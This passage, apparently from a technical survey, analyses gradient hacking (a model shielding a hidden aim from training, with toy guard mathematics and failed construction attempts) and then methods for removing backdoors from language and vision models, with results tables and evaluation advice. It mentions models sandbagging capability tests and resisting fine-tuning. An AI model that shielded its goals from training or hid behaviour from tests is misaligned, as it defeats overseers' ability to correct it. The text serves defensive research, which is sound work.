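At the start, $a = 0$ and the guard contributes nothing to the gradient on the aim, so the aim begins to move. It nearly stops at $a = g/(2c)$, where the two effects balance. But the gradient on the guard's strength is $a^2$, which is now positive, so each training step also weakens the guard and lets the aim move further. With steps of size $s$ and a strong guard, the guard disappears after about $4c^3/(3g^2s)$ steps.

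With $g = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, a guard of strength 5 lasts about 17,000 steps and one of strength 10 lasts about 133,000. So the objection is right that training eventually removes this guard, but a strong one could outlast a training run. The example makes the guard harder to remove by giving it only one adjustable weight, whereas training could weaken a guard in a real network in many places at once. The example also assumes that the guard exists, although a model has no obvious way to build one.

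*Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* describes the same two pressures, one on the weights behind the decision to interfere and one on the weights the interference is meant to change. According to the paper, interference is most plausible where a small change has a large effect on the rest of training. At such a point, a model might only need to succeed briefly.

### Replies based on redundancy and competence

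A commenter on Hubinger's post proposed protecting the guard with redundancy. Suppose a model that classifies cats and dogs has two separate guards. When the aim changes, one makes the model detect whiskers on dogs and the other makes it detect cat eyes. Either is enough to cause a wrong answer, so removing only one wouldn't improve the answer, and the gradient on each is close to zero.

This protection has a gap, because both guards have to switch from inactive to active. If they switch smoothly, the model passes through a stage where they are partly active, and there the gradient can weaken them. *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, a post about an attempt to build a working example by hand, includes a short proof of a related limit in its comments. Let $C(x, y)$ be the combined effect of two copies with outputs $x$ and $y$. If neither copy receives any gradient when they agree, both partial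 derivatives of $C$ are zero whenever $x = y$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dx}C(x,x) = \frac{\partial C}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial y} = 0,$$

so the combined effect is the same whatever the copies agree on. Copies with complete protection can't influence the model's answers.

The proof assumes a continuous function with few kinks, so it doesn't apply to a staircase-shaped function, which is flat almost everywhere but still changes value at the jumps. Rounding in computer arithmetic could also create small steps of this kind. The defender of redundancy adds that the two guards needn't feed into one combining function, since they can interfere with different parts of the model. It is unclear whether a network could learn such an arrangement and keep it during training.

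Another reply, from a critic of the original argument, is that the guard might last if training couldn't weaken it without also making the model less competent. The guard would then itself be entangled with useful abilities, and only that second entanglement would protect the aim. The critic calls this idea even more speculative than the rest.

The objection is also strongest when the training data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, a model's own actions determine what it trains on next, so it could protect an aim without any guard by avoiding situations that would lead to unwanted changes. A trainer could counter this by choosing the situations.

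### Attempts to build a gradient hacker

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes an attempt to design a network in which one part works on the normal task, a second part pursues a different objective, and a mechanism spoils the network's answers unless the second part does well. The mechanism and the different objective have to resist change while still letting gradients through to the second part. The paper considers staircase functions, rounding errors and special features of the architecture, but gives neither a working example nor a proof that one is impossible.

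Another commenter on Hubinger's post had tried a simpler experiment with handwritten digits. The commenter trained a network to make a fixed mistake, such as reading every 3 as an 8, while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. Ordinary fine-tuning still corrected the mistake. The commenter admits to not trying very hard, so the result is weak evidence that a better attempt would also fail to make the mistake persist.

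Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, trained a toy network to resist learning a particular function, such as a sine wave. A commenter asked whether the network could still learn other functions or could no longer learn at all. Even if it could learn others, the result would show only that weights with this selective resistance exist, because an outside training process put the resistance there. The same is true of self-destructing language models, whose designers computed the gradients and adjusted the weights directly. A model that hacked its own gradients would have to create the resistance through its ordinary computation.

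*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues from the record of tamper-resistant models that current models would find it hard to resist supervised fine-tuning. That seems reasonable, since researchers with full access to the weights have struggled to make resistance last. The record is weaker evidence about future models, which might find methods that researchers haven't tried.

Developers could test whether a model can hack its gradients before that ability becomes dangerous. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes instructing a model to resist fine-tuning and measuring whether it learns less. *Scheming AIs* suggests giving a model access to its own weights or another model's and asking it to make specified changes. A model might deliberately do badly on such tests, and one that could already hack its gradients might also defeat the training meant to bring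 out its full ability. Hubinger instead recommends inspecting the model's internals throughout training to catch deceptive reasoning before the model can use gradient hacking to hide it.

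## Cleaning a compromised model: what works and when to start again

An owner who suspects that a model has a harmful behavior can repair or replace it. Researchers have removed several kinds of backdoor while losing only a few points of accuracy, usually using the trigger, a reconstruction of it, or other backdoors they planted themselves. They rarely tested these repairs on backdoors built to resist them, and a slightly altered attack can count as a cure under the usual measure of success. Replacing the model avoids much of this uncertainty, but only if the owner has a clean starting point and trusted data.

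### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues achieved their low-cost removals with a method called TBAR, which estimates the part of the weights that produces the backdoor and subtracts it. The defender first trains the compromised model a little further on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's response, which strengthens the backdoor. The change in the weights during this training serves as the estimate:

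$$\hat{\tau} = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat{\tau}.$$

Here $\theta_b$ is the compromised model's weights and $\theta_{b+t}$ is the weights after the extra training. The defender chooses $\alpha$, the strength of the subtraction, by trying several values on a small validation set.

This works without damage if clean and triggered behavior are separable in the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before the poisoned training, and let $\tau_c$ and $\tau_t$ be the clean and triggered parts of the weight change from that training. The behaviors are separable if the full model, $\theta_0 + \tau_c + \tau_t$, acts like $\theta_0 + \tau_c$ on clean inputs and like $\theta_0 + \tau_t$ on triggered ones.

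Abdelraheem and colleagues checked this by taking the subtracted change as $\tau_t$ and everything else as $\tau_c$. The agreement on clean inputs adds little, because $\theta_0 + \tau_c$ is the repaired model, whose accuracy they had already measured. The models also agreed on triggered inputs, which is more informative because it shows that adding $\tau_t$ alone to the original weights was enough to produce the backdoor.

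The first tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, trained further on three image classification datasets. With 2,000 triggered images, TBAR lowered attack success from over 91% to at most 2%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.1–3.8 points. The researchers then planted backdoors in a larger version of CLIP using 500,000 image-caption pairs. CleanCLIP, in the table, repairs a model by fine-tuning it on 100,000 clean pairs, whereas TBAR used 1,500 triggered ones.

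| Backdoor | Before: accuracy / attack success | CleanCLIP | TBAR, trigger known | TBAR, trigger reconstructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 74.9% / 99.9% | 69.0% / 1.4% | 74.2% / 0.1% | 74.3% / 15.3% |
| Blended | 74.8% / 99.9% | 69.3% / 0.3% | 74.3% / 0.2% | 73.7% / 1.2% |
| WaNet | 74.8% / 99.8% | 70.6% / 0.1% | 74.1% / 0.2% | 74.4% / 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 74.8% / 100% | 70.6% / 73.6% | 72.7% / 0.1% | Not possible |

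For the last column, the defender has only clean images and uses DECREE, which looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model represent different images alike. This pattern serves as the reconstructed trigger, and it doesn't have to match the real one. Attack success with the real trigger often kept falling after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so the researchers kept increasing $\alpha$ for about ten more steps unless accuracy dropped too far. DECREE doesn't find BadCLIP's trigger, so this version of the repair can't be used against BadCLIP.

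Of the backdoors in the table, BadCLIP comes closest to one designed to persist, since its designers optimized the trigger and it survives fine-tuning on clean data. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, though that was about three times the loss from removing the others. The researchers also tested BadMerging, a backdoor designed to survive combining the weights of several models. In one merged model, TBAR lowered the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 0.05% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

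Removal worked less well outside CLIP's usual architecture. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, removing the BadNet backdoor from a scene classifier lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 67.5% and left attack success at 5%. In a transformer trained on images alone, removal lowered accuracy by about 5 points. These comparisons don't include a clean model given the same subtraction, so some of the accuracy loss may be general damage from the subtraction.

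The first-order rule for gradients implies that TBAR should also do more damage to a useful task when the backdoor's gradient aligns with that task's gradient. P-Trojan's gradient does align this way, but nobody appears to have tried TBAR on P-Trojan.

### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken another

Shared structure can make a backdoor easier to remove. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two made it all uppercase or all lowercase, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE." Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

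Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this, because training on text with no triggers left the backdoors intact. They report that the removals didn't harm the models' general performance.

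In Gaperon, removing either of the two language backdoors planted during pretraining also removed the other. Removing the lowercase backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues added much later, weakened both language backdoors. Backdoors can therefore share structure even when different people plant them at different stages of training.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor left them working almost every time, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

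To explain which removals carry over, they measured how much each attention head and MLP layer changed during a removal. If $d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change in component $\ell$ during removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

$$\sum_{\ell} \left| d_i^{(\ell)} - d_j^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

Training aimed at one backdoor usually disabled another once it had brought this distance below some threshold. In the Qwen and Llama models, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success averaged 0.88–0.95. But the distance may be partly a result of the suppression rather than its cause. Once a model stops responding to a trigger, its activations on triggered text will tend to resemble those of any other model that doesn't respond to it. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals that push a component in opposite directions can have a distance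 of zero.

Bouger and colleagues propose a defense based on this effect, in which a developer plants backdoors and then removes them, hoping this also removes an attacker's. They acknowledge two possible weaknesses, neither of which they tested. All their triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore strings of three odd words. An attacker could also design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes.

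*Backdoor Collapse* describes a working version of such a defense. The defender plants two backdoors in the suspect model and trains the last layer to represent their triggers similarly. The model tends to represent the attacker's trigger similarly too, apparently because the strong new training signal overwrites the model's response to it. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when inputs contain the two known triggers. The table gives averages over three hidden triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph) on a sentiment task.

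| Model | Before: accuracy / attack success | Clean fine-tuning | Planting and removing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 93.5% / 95.6% | 93.8% / 41.5% | 94.6% / 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% / 95.0% | 95.7% / 90.3% | 95.4% / 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% / 99.3% | 94.7% / 89.6% | 94.4% / 4.4% |

Average MMLU scores rose by half a point. The defender didn't know the trigger or the hidden behavior but did have clean data from the same task. The hidden behavior in these tests was also simple, as the model just began its answers with "Aha."

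The paper includes one test that it calls adaptive, in which the attacker's model first refuses a harmful request and then complies, so the harmful behavior appears later in the answer. The defense reduced attack success to zero in both models tested, though several ordinary defenses also reached zero in at least one of the two. An attacker who knew the defense would try to keep the hidden trigger out of the cluster, which this test does not attempt.

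Li and Kim's purification method also plants artificial backdoors. Their scores from backdoors that produce insults barely helped against backdoors that cause refusals, and Bouger and colleagues' removals rarely affected backdoors that output fixed sentences. These results suggest that a defender should plant several kinds of backdoor. For example, someone worried about an agent making unauthorized payments should include backdoors that cause unauthorized actions.

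### Reconstructing a trigger's effect from clean images

A defender can also reconstruct what a trigger does inside a model without reconstructing the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* does this for image classifiers. For each class $k$, the defender finds the smallest shift $s$ in the last layer's activations that would make the model assign every clean image to that class:

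$$\min_{s}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(h_i + s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every image } i \text{ and class } j \ne k.$$

The vector $h_i$ holds the activations for image $i$, and $w_k$ holds the output weights for class $k$. Backdoor training tends to move the boundary of the attacker's class closer to ordinary images, so an unusually small shift moves those images into it. The defender then fine-tunes the model to classify images correctly even after this shift.

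The table compares this method with two other fine-tuning repairs, averaged over six backdoors. SAU trains on small image changes that fool the model.

| Data | Before: accuracy / attack success | Reconstructed shift | FT-SAM | SAU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% / 99.7% | 92.2% / 2.4% | 92.9% / 2.0% | 90.0% / 1.1% |
| Traffic signs | 94.2% / 99.0% | 93.9% / 2.4% | 94.6% / 34.1% | 92.9% / 0.1% |

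All three methods used 5% of the training data. The reconstructed shift kept more accuracy than SAU on both datasets and was more reliable than FT-SAM on traffic signs. A defender has to choose how small a shift must be to count as suspicious, and the researchers used different thresholds for different datasets.

The six backdoors predate the method, and their triggers all send images from every other class to a single target. If a trigger worked on only one source class, as the entangled watermark does, the boundary would need to move closer only to that class. The smallest shift for all images might then look normal, and the defender wouldn't know which class to repair.

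### Why attack success rate can mislead

Attack success rate often counts only the attacker's exact response, so it can miss near-copies. The re-evaluation of head ablation in Llama-2 found such near-copies, including "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry." It also covered a second repair by Yu and colleagues, which builds a vector from the heads that carry the backdoor and subtracts it from one layer's activations. This repair appeared to remove 95% of the backdoor in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen2.5-7B.

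A stricter measure of the repair is how many good answers it restores. If $G$ is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair, and $G_0$ is the share expected from a model without a backdoor, the remaining effect is $1 - G/G_0$. In Llama-2, $G$ was 30.5% and $G_0$ was 65.6%, so 54% of the effect remained. In Qwen, 72% remained.

The exact-match measure also led to the wrong choice of layer for the edit. Layer 20 of Llama-2 scored best, but after an edit at that layer, 69.5% of the repaired model's answers were the single sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." The same edit at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

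Image classifiers have a similar problem. A repaired model may stop assigning triggered images to the attacker's class but still misclassify them. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* therefore reports a third measure, which shows how far a repaired model falls short of classifying triggered images correctly. The table gives medians over many attacks, datasets and architectures. All figures are ratios multiplied by 100, and lower is better. IMS is the paper's own pruning method.

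| Clean images per class | Method | Loss of accuracy | Attack success | Shortfall on triggered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | SAU | 23.5 | 1.9 | 57.7 |
| 2 | FT-SAM | 19.0 | 4.6 | 55.3 |
| 2 | IMS | 17.3 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| 100 | SAU | 4.5 | 2.3 | 37.1 |
| 100 | FT-SAM | 0.0 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| 100 | IMS | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21.2 |

SAU has the lowest attack success of the three methods in both settings, but also the largest shortfall. If a car misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it, the error is dangerous whether or not the car picks the class the attacker chose.

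The table also shows that apparent entanglement depends on how much data the defender has. FT-SAM's median loss of accuracy is 19 with two images per class and zero with 100. The models and backdoors are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the amount of data.

### A sound test of a repair

A test that can distinguish cheap removal, costly removal and mere suppression needs at least four parts.

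1. **Measure utility at several strengths of the repair.** The result is a curve of utility against remaining behavior, which is a practical estimate of the removal cost $C(e)$. A single setting can mislead. In CLIP, one or two passes of gradient ascent on triggered images worked about as well as TBAR, but further passes often caused sharp drops in accuracy. The utility test should also include tasks outside the repair data. After the BadNet attack on a smaller CLIP, the model scored 63.2% on a separate scene recognition task. CleanCLIP lowered this to 56.5%, and TBAR lowered it to 61.5%.

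2. **Vary the triggers and judge the meaning of the response.** The tests should include partial triggers, different positions and different wording. A person or another model should then grade whether the answer is useful.

3. **Apply the same edits to a clean model.** The clean model should have the same architecture and similar training, so that its loss of utility shows the repair's general damage.

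4. **Check for quick relearning.** The tester trains the repaired model and a clean one briefly on a few poisoned examples, and compares how fast the behavior appears in each.

The relearning check matters even if the owner never plans to fine-tune the model, because an attacker may be able to reactivate a suppressed backdoor without further training. Min and colleagues describe an attack that does this to a repaired classifier using only queries to the model.

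The number of trials matters too. The test of late-appearing behavior in *Backdoor Collapse* used 26 samples. If none of 26 independent trials succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a success.

Researchers who planted the backdoor can run all of this. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, but can rehearse the repair by planting a test backdoor in a copy of the model and trying to remove it. A good result shows that the repair works on that kind of backdoor in that model, but a hidden backdoor could still be harder to remove.

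### Choosing a repair by what the owner has

Repair is much easier when the owner knows the trigger and the response, because they can use TBAR or train on triggered inputs with correct answers, then measure whether the repair worked. But triggers are hard to find. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models and tried to recover the triggers, assuming the defender knew what the attacker wanted the model to do. A standard gradient-based prompt search found other strings that produced the same behavior, but never the planted trigger. Their best method, which also used curvature, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

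A string that makes a model comply with harmful requests isn't necessarily the trigger. In many of these models, scanning the vocabulary found plenty of unrelated words with the same effect, evidently because planting the backdoor had weakened refusals in general. An owner who unlearned the first such string might leave the real trigger in place, although Bouger and colleagues' results give some hope that the unlearning would spread to it.

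Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. One of their reasons is that models respond to countless harmless cues, such as "Respond Spanish:" before a text, much as they would to a backdoor trigger, so a search for any unusual response produces too many false alarms. This is a good argument about finding backdoors, but it applies less to removing them, since *Backdoor Collapse* reduced attack success to a few percent without using any information about the goal. An owner who doesn't know the goal still couldn't tell whether the repair had worked.

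An owner with clean data can reconstruct a trigger or its effect, plant other backdoors and then remove them, or use one of the stronger fine-tuning methods. Plain fine-tuning is a poor first choice for language models because it left attack success at about 90% in two of the three models in *Backdoor Collapse*. Even the stronger methods can lower accuracy a lot when there are only a few examples per class.

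If the owner has **a clean reference model** that can already do everything they need, they should use it. More often, the reference is the public model that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect one, and it lacks the abilities that fine-tuning added. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* shows how such a model can help. The researchers studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, and a second model. In the main tests, the attacker had changed only the adapter that connects the image encoder to the language model.

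The defender trains the public adapter on a few clean examples for 2–16 steps, then compares the main directions of the resulting weight change with those of the suspect adapter's change. In each of the six attacks on LLaVA, most of the suspect directions were within 30° of the clean ones, but one was more than 70° away. Removing every suspect direction more than 50° from the clean ones reduced attack success to nearly zero and preserved performance on ordinary inputs.

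When the researchers kept only the unusual direction and deleted everything else, the backdoor worked poorly, so it must also have depended on the useful directions. Removing the unusual direction did little harm because the useful abilities didn't depend on it. The six attacks predate this defense, so none was designed to keep the backdoor within the directions that clean training uses.

**The original training data.** An owner who has the data can look for the poisoned examples, delete them and train again. Hughes and colleagues advise against assuming this access, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples and an outside auditor may never see the data. The search also has to be thorough. Abdelraheem and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training data was enough to plant a backdoor. In a dataset of 500,000 images, that would be 50 images. Bouger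 and colleagues cite a similar finding for language models, in which the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grew with model size.

An owner who has only the model can still restrict what it does. For example, the owner of the banking agent could require a person to approve every transfer to a new recipient. That would stop the unrequested payment even if no one found the trigger. But it protects only against harms the owner has thought of, and it makes the agent less convenient.

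### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

In theory, an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing anything about it. Goldwasser and colleagues count removal as successful if the cleaned model is nearly the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. The owner decides in advance what kind of clean model to aim for, such as one from an honest training run.

One method applies to tasks with yes-or-no inputs. Any such task can be written as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of "yes" answers among some chosen inputs is odd or even. If the true answers depend on a few parities with large weights, a model that is accurate on average must contain those parities too, whatever the attacker did to particular inputs. The defender uses a known algorithm to list them by querying the model, discards the weights the model gives them, and estimates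 new ones from trusted data. The attacker can't change the list without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

A second method repairs one answer at a time when the true answers are close to a linear function. The defender wants the correct value at a point $x^*$ that the attacker may have corrupted. They pick two random points on a line through $x^*$, query the model at both, and extrapolate linearly from those values to $x^*$. They choose the points so that each, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input, where the model is probably right. They repeat this and take the median to guard against occasional bad values.

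The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions $n$, and the defender needs no labeled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples that grows with $n$. The price is accuracy. If $x^*$ is the center of a ball in 100 dimensions, the two random points will typically lie about 98.5% and 99.5% of the way to the edge. If the model's values there are wrong by $\epsilon$ in opposite directions, the estimate at $x^*$ is wrong by

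$$\frac{0.995\,\epsilon + 0.985\,\epsilon}{0.995 - 0.985} = 198\,\epsilon.$$

The attacker can also control where the answer falls within the permitted error. A refined version reduces both problems if the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

This defense queries points far from the input, unlike the more familiar defense of averaging a model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input. An attacker who wants to control the answer at $x^*$ can corrupt the whole neighborhood around it, so that averaging over that neighborhood returns the attacker's answer. But the attacker can't corrupt most of the input space without ruining the model's accuracy.

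The methods require the true answers to be close to a suitable function and the inputs to follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this kind of removal can't work for arbitrary distributions. The defender can easily test the model's average accuracy but usually has to trust that the true answers meet the first requirement. A language model's task doesn't fit these conditions, since nobody can write down the distribution of its inputs and its correct answers don't follow a simple formula.

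### When to replace the model

Repair makes sense if it can reduce the harmful behavior to an acceptable level while keeping the model useful enough, and if the repaired model also passes the relearning check. Otherwise the owner has to choose among the other options.

| Option | What it requires | Main remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing or short fine-tuning | The trigger, a reconstruction of it, or clean data | The behavior is only suppressed, or a resistant backdoor remains |
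| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint that predates the poisoning, trusted data and compute | The checkpoint or the data are poisoned too |
| Distillation into new weights | A clean starting model, many clean inputs and compute | The behavior passes through the old model's answers |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | Control over how the model runs | Missed triggers and false alarms |
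| Withdrawal | A substitute, or the ability to do without the model | Other people keep using their copies |

Retraining from an earlier checkpoint is often the best choice when the attacker got in during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, and the owner may be able to start again from a public base model. If redoing the fine-tuning takes a day, it is hard to justify spending weeks on a repair that may not work. Retraining is much less attractive when the backdoor was planted during pretraining, as in Gaperon, because a checkpoint from before the attack may lack most of the model's abilities.

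Distillation suits an owner who has plenty of inputs but no longer has the data behind the model's special abilities. The new model should start from separate, clean weights. *Backdoor Collapse* tested a kind of distillation that takes less compute, in which a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model teaches the original, and attack success stayed between 55% and 89% on average. Even with new weights, some of the harmful behavior can transfer to the new model, as happened with entangled watermarks. Unlearning the behavior in the old model first should reduce that risk.

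Filtering leaves the model's abilities intact, but false alarms can make it impractical when triggers are rare. For example, the detector for P-Trojan's trigger flagged 10% of clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, that rate produces about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered input. Filters are more useful when the harmful action is rare and easy to recognize, like a payment to a stranger. They offer no protection once someone else downloads the weights and runs the model without the filters.

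Withdrawing the model is the right choice when a single failure would do serious harm and the owner can neither verify a repair nor restrict the model enough to prevent that harm. The small company with the banking agent will then often have to go back to the public base model, which can't yet do the job as well, and pay to retrain it on data the company trusts.
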